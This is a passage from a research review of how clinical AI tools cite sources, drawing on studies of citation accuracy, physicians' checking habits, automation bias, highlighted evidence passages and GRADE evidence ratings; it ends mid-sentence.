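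Those two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster, with several in some answers and none in others. If they were scattered at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half were. A physician who checks one citation therefore learns something about the rest of the answer, though not enough to skip checking the statement that matters most.

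GPT-4o is old, but later measurements have not shown that the problem is solved. In *OpenBioRQ*, between 13% and 57% of the real citations from three 2026 models did not support the claim at all. With a second AI judge, the range was 8% to 65%. The models were working on research questions with no known answer, so mismatches may be less common for ordinary clinical questions.

The AI Overviews study is more recent and covers more ordinary questions. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and received 3,481 overviews. Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Only about 40% of factual statements had a citation that supported them, counting the uncited claims but leaving out statements whose cited pages the researchers could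 not read.

Citations were also missing more often where readers needed them most. Of the 3,481 overviews, 327 (9.4%) cited nothing.

| Type of question | Overviews with no sources |
|---|---|
| Low complexity | 4.2% |
| Medium complexity | 6.0% |
| High complexity | 10.6% |
| Low risk | 6.4% |
| Medium risk | 8.1% |
| High risk | 17.6% |

Questions whose overviews had no sources averaged 73.5 words, and the others averaged 40.5. Length seems to explain part of the pattern. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, only 5.8% of overviews had no sources, and these were less concentrated in high-risk questions. The researchers also assigned the risk levels themselves, based on the questions' themes. Still, a clinician's question about a complicated patient is likely to be long, so developers of clinical tools should check whether their tools also omit sources more often when questions are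 long.

### Real sources, wrong readings

Reading errors are harder to find because the source does address the point. Ahmed and colleagues found only two contradictions in the 200 pairs they checked, but the system they checked was built specifically to make its claims traceable. In one contradiction, the system cited a paper for a figure of 6% when the paper reported that 4.2% of patients had a particular antibody. In the other, it cited a review of one nerve disease to support a claim about a similar disease.

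Pharmacists have found more serious errors in OpenEvidence. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a paper by Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the school, and colleagues. OpenEvidence gave incorrect dosing advice for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question.

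These examples do not show how often OpenEvidence makes such errors, but they do show why knowing that every cited study exists is little reassurance, since a real study may not apply to the question. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviews early evaluations that also found errors of interpretation. In those evaluations, the tool did best on structured questions that followed guidelines, and its accuracy varied in complex cases.

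The reading test is fairly easy to apply to a dose, because a pharmacist can compare one number with the drug's official label. It is harder to tell whether a study applies to a question about miscarriage, because that may depend on details in the methods section that are missing from both the answer and the abstract.

### Are well-cited answers more accurate?

In the AI Overviews study, the share of supported statements in an overview had essentially no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign the scores, using criteria that physicians had written for each question. Among short questions the correlation was 0.06, which is statistically significant but too small to be useful to a reader. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources scored 39.2%.

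Omissions may be part of the explanation. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and a citation can only support a statement that is there. An overview might have a supporting source for every sentence and still omit the symptom that should send a patient to hospital. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that the model may answer mostly from memory, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Either would make the citations a poor guide to accuracy. Errors by the two automatic graders would also weaken the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.01.

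Comparisons of specialised tools with general models are also inconclusive. Two blinded studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in a medical journal (Spichak, 2026), reports that the general models did better. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to newer or equivalent general models.

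| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 100, from an enterprise version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physician graders | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Grading | each answer scored separately | two answers compared |
| Did better | general models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. Physicians may take different questions to different tools, and each tool may suit the questions it usually gets. This can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on 187 HealthBench questions in the study by Feng and colleagues. The NYU team also used HealthBench and found the reverse, but with three AI models as judges. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges generally agreed with physicians about the best system but often ranked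 the others differently.

Both studies also have disputed or awkward ties to industry. OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It says they asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and published the paper after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and institution required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. For the other study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians who graded the answers, although none of the researchers was affiliated with the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Just over half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the others.

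Zhao and colleagues, at hospitals and research institutes in China, tested ten systems on Chinese-language questions and found that the ranking could change within a single benchmark. OpenEvidence came first on 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, with 44.7% of the available points, but seventh on 852 cases that stated the clinical question outright, with 36.3%. The researchers used OpenEvidence through its website and gave the other systems fixed prompts, so the conditions were not quite equal.

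A system can evidently use a rule correctly without showing where it comes from. In the laboratory cases, the systems earned on average 36.6% of the points for applying evidence to the patient, but only 16.5% for stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it. OpenEvidence scored highest on applying evidence, at 70.2%, while no system scored above 34.4% on stating the rule and its source.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of citations on accuracy. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search, so those models could cite sources too. The systems also differed in their underlying models, document collections and instructions. A better-controlled test would give the same model the same questions with and without retrieval. Kim, Sohn and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and found that its answers were slightly less factual with retrieval.

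The study by Feng and colleagues hints that visible citations can make an answer seem more accurate. They randomly assigned about a third of the graders to see the citations along with the answers. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 24.7 points among graders who saw only the text and 35.7 points among those who also saw the citations. Its lead on how easy the answers were to verify rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points. The confidence intervals for the two accuracy figures overlap slightly, so some of the increase in the accuracy lead may be due to chance. Citations may also have helped graders notice real errors, or recognise OpenEvidence by its style.

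## Do clinicians check the sources or defer to them?

Clinicians can catch a bad citation only by reading the source, and the limited evidence suggests they seldom open it. In one experiment, physicians had to assess every cited passage before they could change an answer. They corrected many of their own mistakes but also gave up right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

### How often people open a source

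In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots to answer general questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. They recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with a chatbot whose references the researchers had rated poorly for accuracy.

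The twelve students had nothing at stake, so their behavior is weak evidence of how physicians behave, and mouse movements can't show whether someone read a source's name on the screen. But the researchers asked the students to judge each answer's accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check. People may check more when the questions are harder. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, laypeople who saw no sign of uncertainty opened a link for more than half of the medical questions.

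The evidence on clinicians comes mainly from interviews. According to Gizmodo, most doctors NBC asked said they click on the sources in OpenEvidence only when a result is unexpected. This habit saves time and will catch some errors, but not those that match what the doctor already believes. It also works badly on unfamiliar topics, where the doctor has no firm expectations, and many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own specialty. The Swiss commentary *OpenEvidence* instead advises physicians to check the sources of any answer that guides treatment, especially when the question is far from their usual practice.

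A tool's logs could show how often clinicians check the sources, but no company seems to have published such figures. The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence covered only who asked questions and what they asked about.

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians readily gave the model details of the case, but scanned its output for a single piece of confirming information and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers had them first write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. The study looked at AI output in general, so it doesn't show how often clinicians would open a citation, but those looking for confirmation have little reason to open one.

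Health professionals report more careful checking when the AI's text goes into a patient's record. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 regular users of generative AI for clinical documents said they checked 70.3% of its outputs line by line, on average. Those who trusted the output more checked less of it. The rate for cited sources is probably lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence and checking a recommendation against a journal article takes a clinician much longer than checking a discharge letter against a familiar case.

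### Trust in random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations, even irrelevant ones. They recruited 303 laypeople online and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. The answers were cut to three sentences and came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a Google search had found for the answer. For others, they were pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

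Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, adding citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.268. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points over no citations could easily be due to chance, given how much the ratings varied. The model also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes all its results look more certain than they are. A safer conclusion is that replacing relevant citations with random ones lowered trust only slightly, by about a quarter of a point.

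Most participants would not have noticed that a citation was irrelevant. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see its web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 42% of participants did it at least once. More people looked when answers had five citations (59 of 101) than when they had one (24 of 96).

Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but it is unclear from the experiment whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their trust in the next few answers did not fall after they checked one of these irrelevant sources.

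Specialists also favour answers with visible sources. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. UroBot scored 84% for how easily they could verify its sources, and ChatGPT scored 35%. The urologists also trusted UroBot more. That extra trust may have been justified, because UroBot also scored higher for correct recommendations (73% to 50%). But the urologists gave these scores themselves, and the visible sources may have influenced their judgement, as may have happened with the graders in the study by Feng and colleagues.

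### An experiment with 46 physicians

Trust ratings don't show whether clinicians make different decisions because of citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied decisions directly. Their participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, which gave 736 decisions in total. Every question had three steps:

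1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw the option that an AI tool had chosen, along with up to five documents it cited, and marked each as "Supports" or "Does not support".
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers built the tool, CORA, for the study. It searches European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and if not, rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The researchers told physicians to rate the documents regardless of whether they thought CORA's answer was right. The researchers also highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that their reputations would not influence the ratings. They did not tell the physicians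 that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

After 46 physicians saw CORA's answers and sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong decisions and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one.

Chanda and colleagues also calculated how often physicians adopted correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept a correct answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Each rate was about 64%, but the rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one document supported CORA's answer.

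| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong one, but in only two of 25 when they saw no support for it.

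Support from the citations was a useful but imperfect sign that CORA was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of these when most of the raters saw support and on 65.8% when they did not. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that physicians saw a supporting citation in 46 of those, so a physician who relied on missing support to spot errors would have missed half of them. Physicians saw a supporting citation for about 81% of CORA's right answers.

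A lack of visible support was also a poor reason to reject the answer. In 75 disagreements, physicians saw no support for CORA's answer and either CORA or the physicians were right. CORA was right in 50 of them. The physicians resisted almost all of the wrong answers but ended up right in only 40 of the 75 cases, ten fewer than if they had followed CORA every time.

If the physicians had always followed CORA's advice, they would have been right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than they achieved with its help. They lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by resisting wrong advice. This doesn't justify following CORA blindly, because it was answering exam questions for which its library had suitable material.

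Wrong advice accounts for only 17 of the 23 new errors, according to the figures in the table. In the other six, CORA had apparently chosen the same right answer as the physician, who then switched to a wrong one. Some of these may have been slips. Others may have occurred because the cited text didn't seem to support the right answer. If so, poor citations can do harm even when the advice is right.

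### What the design leaves open

The link between perceived support and deference may not be causal. The physicians rated the documents after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to mark its sources as supportive. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, which would make both the answers and their sources more persuasive. The researchers did not control which citations physicians saw as supportive, so they can't rule out either explanation.

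The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so physicians might have made just as many corrections, and just as many new errors, from the answer alone. It had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, either. A second look probably explains little of the gain, though, because CORA had the right answer in all 110 corrections. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer.

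The figures for resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations, not the physicians' judgement of them, for making wrong answers look well founded. They argue that no source could truly have supported those answers. But a guideline can support a wrong answer if it is out of date, for example, and an exam's answer key can contain mistakes. In such cases, a physician who marks the document as supportive has read it correctly. The physicians also disagreed quite often about individual documents, which suggests that many of the ratings were difficult.

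The conditions were favourable to CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA classified its search results as sufficient. In everyday use, a tool would also have to handle the other questions. The physicians were working in their own field and saw the text of every citation without clicking. They could not see where a document came from, though, and might have deferred more if the name of a well-known journal had appeared beside each citation.

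### Wrong advice without any sources

Physicians also follow wrong advice that has no citations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

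About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for physicians. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

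These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The course evidently did not prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped at all.

Chanda and colleagues point out that the AI advice in this trial came without displayed evidence. Physicians can therefore follow a wrong answer even when it has no citations. The two studies can't show whether citations make the problem worse, because one scored diagnostic reasoning, the other counted changed answers, and they used different physicians, questions and AI systems.

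Together they suggest that physicians would not resist wrong answers without citations at the 92.0% rate seen for wrong answers with unsupportive citations. A cited document that fails to support an answer gives the physician a reason to reject it, which is missing when the answer has no citations. Citations may therefore protect physicians from some errors and lead them into others. The overall rate of 64.6% is the right comparison for a group that sees no citations.

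### A correction or a substitute for checking

The evidence could mean that sources are a net benefit. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, corrections outnumbered new errors by almost five to one, and 93 of the 110 corrections came when physicians saw support for CORA's answer.

This holds even if we assume, pessimistically, that perceived support caused the whole difference between the rows of the table. Support would then raise adoption of right advice by 43 percentage points and lower resistance to wrong advice by 57. In the study, clinicians disagreed with right advice 171 times and with wrong advice 48 times, so support would lead to about 73 more corrections and 27 more new errors. It would do more harm than good overall only if each new error did more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a correction prevents.

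Chanda and colleagues consider it more dangerous for a physician to abandon a right answer than to miss a correction from the AI. But for a patient who receives the wrong treatment, it makes no difference whether the physician chose it unaided or took it from the AI. Errors that the AI introduces deserve extra weight only if they tend to occur in more serious cases, or if they are harder to catch later because a citation appears to justify them. There is little evidence yet for or against either possibility.

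The balance also depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the physician. On the same pessimistic assumption, support would reduce accuracy if the AI were right in fewer than about 57% of the disagreements in which either it or the physician is right. In the study, it was right in 78% of them. A stronger model should do better still. With the same search system, GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of the 2,207 exam questions for which the search had found enough material. But an expert working on a rare condition might often know better than the AI, and a persuasive citation could then do that expert more harm than good.

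Alternatively, physicians may see that an answer has references, assume that someone could verify it, and not check it themselves. The laypeople in Ding and colleagues' experiment behaved much like this, since few looked at the citations and random ones reduced trust in the answers only slightly. Doctors who open sources only when an answer surprises them may be doing the same. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps of the image areas that influenced an AI made radiologists defer faster to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong.

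Chanda and colleagues' own experiment supports this reading less strongly than they suggest, because the physicians had to rate each source before they could continue. Those who gave up a right answer had either looked at the evidence and misjudged it, or been persuaded by the answer before they looked. A tool can put the relevant text in front of clinicians who don't open the sources, but more prompting will help little if they read the text and still misjudge it. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a compulsory check before a physician changes an answer, but their physicians had already completed one form of that check, and 15 of the 23 who saw support for a wrong answer still switched to it.

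The decisions measured so far fit the net-benefit reading better, while the little that is known about everyday use fits the other. Both can be true, because a tool can raise average accuracy mainly through its answers even if clinicians barely check its citations. Retrieval added only 1.4 points to Llama-4's accuracy on the exam questions, so most of the physicians' gain probably came from what the model had learned in training. The displayed sources helped only if the same physicians would have done worse with the same answers alone.

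### An experiment that could settle it

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the answer and the citations separately. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each paired with documents that support the answer, documents that are only on the same topic, documents that contradict it, or no documents. Physicians who already like an answer may judge its sources more favorably, and random assignment would remove this problem.

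The most informative comparison would be between wrong answers shown with documents on the same topic and wrong answers shown with none. If physicians abandoned their own correct answers more often when they saw the documents, the appearance of support would be causing harm. For right answers, comparing documents that support them with no documents would show how many more of their own mistakes physicians correct when they have sources. Documents that contradict the answer would test whether physicians read closely enough to notice the conflict. A wrong answer with documents that truly support it would be the hardest pairing to create, because the researchers would have to use outdated guidance or invent a source.

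Such a study would need to be much larger than the existing one by Chanda and colleagues, which had 48 relevant decisions in total. A decision is relevant only if the physician is right at first and the AI is wrong. Detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 65% to 50% with the usual statistical standards would require about 170 relevant decisions for each kind of evidence. If each physician answered 16 questions, the AI was wrong on half of them and physicians were right at first on about half of those, each physician would supply about four relevant decisions. The study would then need roughly 170 physicians to cover all four kinds of evidence, and more to account for similar decisions by the same person.

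The researchers could also let some physicians choose whether to open the documents, and record which ones they open and for how long. Without this group, the experiment would measure how well physicians judge evidence they are given, but not how often they would look at it during a working day.

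## Does marking the supporting passage help?

When a tool cites a 40-page guideline, highlighting the supporting sentence saves the clinician from searching for it. In one experiment, highlights helped laypeople find errors in summaries of medical notes, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with clinicians reading source-linked answers. Studies with medical images suggest that marking the images helps clinicians work faster but does little to protect them from wrong advice.

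### From the whole document to a single phrase

Suppose a tool advises that three days of antibiotics are enough for a bladder infection and cites a guideline (invented for this example). The tool can show the support for that advice at five levels.

| Level | What the tool shows | What the physician still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document | the guideline's title and a link | find the right chapter |
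| Section | "Chapter 4: Length of treatment" | read several pages |
| Passage | the paragraph on bladder infections | find the relevant sentence |
| Sentence | "Three days are sufficient in women under 65." | compare it with the answer and the patient |
| Phrase | "Three days are sufficient" | read the words around it |

Marking a shorter passage leaves clinicians less to read but also gives them less context. Here the patient is 78, and the full sentence limits the advice to women under 65, but the highlighted phrase omits that limit.

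Physicians can fail to find the evidence for an answer even when the tool has stored its exact location. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divided 142 publications into 1,294 pieces and recorded where each came from. Five physicians used it for 10 to 15 minutes and tried to find the evidence for its answers in the original PDFs. Four reported finding both the publication and the passage, but the fifth found only the publication. All five still gave the system the top score for how easy it was to locate evidence, so satisfaction ratings may not reveal this problem. Five people are too few to estimate how often it happens, but showing the passage beside the answer would have made the search unnecessary.

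### Quoting first or searching afterwards

A tool can highlight supporting passages in two ways. It can select passages first, write the answer from them and record which passage each statement came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, which extracts facts from a patient's notes and then writes a summary from them. Alternatively, the tool can write the answer first and then search for text that matches each sentence, though the highlights may look the same on the screen.

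If the tool searches for a supporting passage after writing the answer, the marked text may not have influenced the answer. For example, the model may have written "three days" from memory before the search found a guideline containing those words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced what the model wrote. Checking only whether a citation supports a statement does not test for that influence.

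A model that cites as it writes can also choose its citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model trained to cite its sources, on general questions with Wikipedia pages as sources. They took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to another document, and asked the question again. When the new answer contained the same phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

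The added phrase contained no facts, so the model probably cited these documents because the words matched. Because the researchers planted the phrases, the 57% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have taken its answer from a proper source and then cited the altered document as well.

A physician can rely on a highlighted sentence that establishes the advice, however the model produced that advice. But a search for matching text favours text that agrees with the answer. If the model reproduces an outdated recommendation from its training data, the search could find the old edition of the guideline and mark a sentence that matches the answer.

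A developer can reduce this bias by choosing what to mark without reference to the answer. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, which also hid the sources' names, a language model highlighted sentences relevant to the question or to any of the answer options, without access to the tool's choice. For the bladder infection, the same rule would mark sentences about three, five and seven days, regardless of which the tool recommended.

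This rule doesn't remove every bias. The same model, Llama-4 Scout, chose the answers and marked the passages, so it could have misread a passage the same way both times. Every physician saw the highlights, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. Physicians still often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Written answers have no fixed options, so a developer would have to tell the program to mark everything relevant to the question.

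### Checking summaries of medical records

The best evidence for text highlights comes from laypeople. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) recruited 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, to read medical notes beside summaries written by GPT-4. Notes were typically 300 words long and summaries 150. When links were on, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note. Each person answered four questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors and four about summaries that physicians had verified, with links for half of the questions.

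| | No links | Phrase-level links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, summary with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct, verified summary | 75% | 90% |
| Average time, summary with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The gain was statistically significant with faulty summaries but not with verified ones (p = 0.08). Participants were about as confident without links as with them, so most of those misled by an error probably never noticed it.

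The researchers created the links after the summary, by asking GPT-4 to match each claim to the note. A highlight made this way may not show where a statement came from, but it can still help people check it. For example, one summary said the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked line described the patient's hypertension as stable, which exposed the mistake. Experts reviewed 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported.

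Clinicians checking a source-linked answer would probably gain less than the study's participants did. The researchers designed the questions so that people had to notice the conflict between the summary and the note, and the entire note was on the screen. Physicians would spot more errors without help, and the text that exposes an error in a treatment recommendation may be in a document the tool never retrieved.

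Highlights can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlights linking the answers to facts in the questions made the students faster, but also tended to make them believe wrong answers. The model had highlighted the facts while answering, so the highlights may have seemed to support its mistakes. *HoT* also cites earlier research in which poor highlights reduced people's accuracy.

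The studies with physicians are small and don't isolate the effect of marking a passage. Verma and colleagues had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the health record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references at the bottom. With the summary, they took 9.5 minutes on average and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. Without it, they took 10.3 minutes and answered 88.1% correctly. Neither difference was significant. The physicians valued the references, but one suggestion was to show them when the reader points at a statement, so that the reader doesn't have to scroll down each time.

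Making each check faster may not shorten the whole review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports with charts beside the matching text. This layout helped them check each section, but the total time did not fall because they were responsible for every statement and still checked them all. Clinicians would have to skip some checks to save much time. A main concern in workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that highlights evidence in ultrasound reports, was that the highlights would falsely reassure people, who might then skim critical fields and miss errors.

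### What experiments with images found

Experiments with medical images give the closest controlled evidence on how clinicians respond to marks. The largest, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in two written cases without AI and six with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses.

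The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating, while the other 231 saw only the rating. The heatmap coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. Some models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The table shows the change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0%, as reported by Physician's Weekly (2023).

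| | Rating only | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With biased models, the heatmap recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that could be due to chance. The clinicians had a clue that something was wrong, since the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a heatmap shows only which area influenced a model, and the clinician has to work out why.

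Specialists can be critical of heatmaps when researchers ask about them directly. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2% of the time.

Chanda and colleagues cite a 2024 study on radiologists' faster deference to AI. That study used boxes that radiologists had drawn around the important area of a chest X-ray, not heatmaps. The participants, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians, each read eight X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw the boxes, and the other saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison.

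| | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician correct, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. The measure of deference divided agreement by time, so it could rise just because physicians decided sooner. When the AI was wrong, physicians did not make significantly more wrong diagnoses with boxes. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no marks.

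*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that marks on the image helped physicians who weren't radiologists, but all the advice in that experiment was correct. Highlighted text may protect clinicians from wrong advice better than image marks do, because a physician can compare a sentence directly with the advice. But a sentence can also support wrong advice much more persuasively than a coloured patch on an X-ray. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment that includes wrong answers.

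### What a highlight leaves out

A highlighted sentence can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the document. In the bladder-infection case, the tool might mark "Cure rates were equal after three and seven days" in the cited trial. A physician who reads only that sentence could miss a note in the methods section that the trial excluded women over 75, a lower dose in a table for patients with failing kidneys, and more relapses after three days in the results.

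Omissions are common in AI summaries of patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 summaries and reported 46 omissions but only five hallucinations (invented content). The true number of omissions was probably higher, because the physicians could report only those they noticed. Links from a summary to its source don't reveal omissions directly, because a missing fact has no words in the summary to link from. Kambhamettu and colleagues' display partly solves this by letting readers highlight every passage in the note that the summary used, so they can see what it left out in the unmarked text.

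Software can also search for omissions. *CARE* (2026) tested a program that flags source sentences missing from a medical summary. Three clinician co-authors each reviewed 25 documents. Without flags, they identified 50.4% of true omissions. With flags, the share rose to 79.0%, but this counts every omission the program flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The share that the clinicians themselves marked rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not significant.

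False alarms are another problem. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranked possible omissions in 25 AI summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten for each. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. Neither considered the other 109 (44%) meaningful. A rival method using GPT-5-mini did worse, with 83 candidates considered meaningful by at least one clinician and 17 by both.

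A tool that cites trials and guidelines could show a shorter list beside each highlighted sentence: whom the trial excluded, whether the dose differs for other groups, and any conflicting result in the same document. Researchers could test this by giving physicians cases in which one of those details makes the advice wrong for the patient, and counting how many notice the problem with and without the list.

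## How should the strength of the evidence be shown?

A clinician may confirm that a cited sentence supports the answer and still not know whether the study behind it is any good. Guideline writers rate evidence with the GRADE method, and two AI tools for clinicians now show automated ratings modelled partly on it. These ratings are much quicker to produce than a formal assessment, but they skip some of its steps, and clinicians could mistake a rating of the evidence for a rating of the answer.

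### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a guideline panel's recommendation. More than 110 guideline organisations endorse it, according to Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

Raters judge certainty for one outcome at a time, such as death or side effects, and consider all the studies of that outcome together. They rate it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Observational studies compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. Their evidence starts at low, because the two groups may have differed from the outset in ways that statistics can't fully correct. Five problems can then lower the rating. The examples in the table are invented and concern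 how long to treat a bladder infection with antibiotics.

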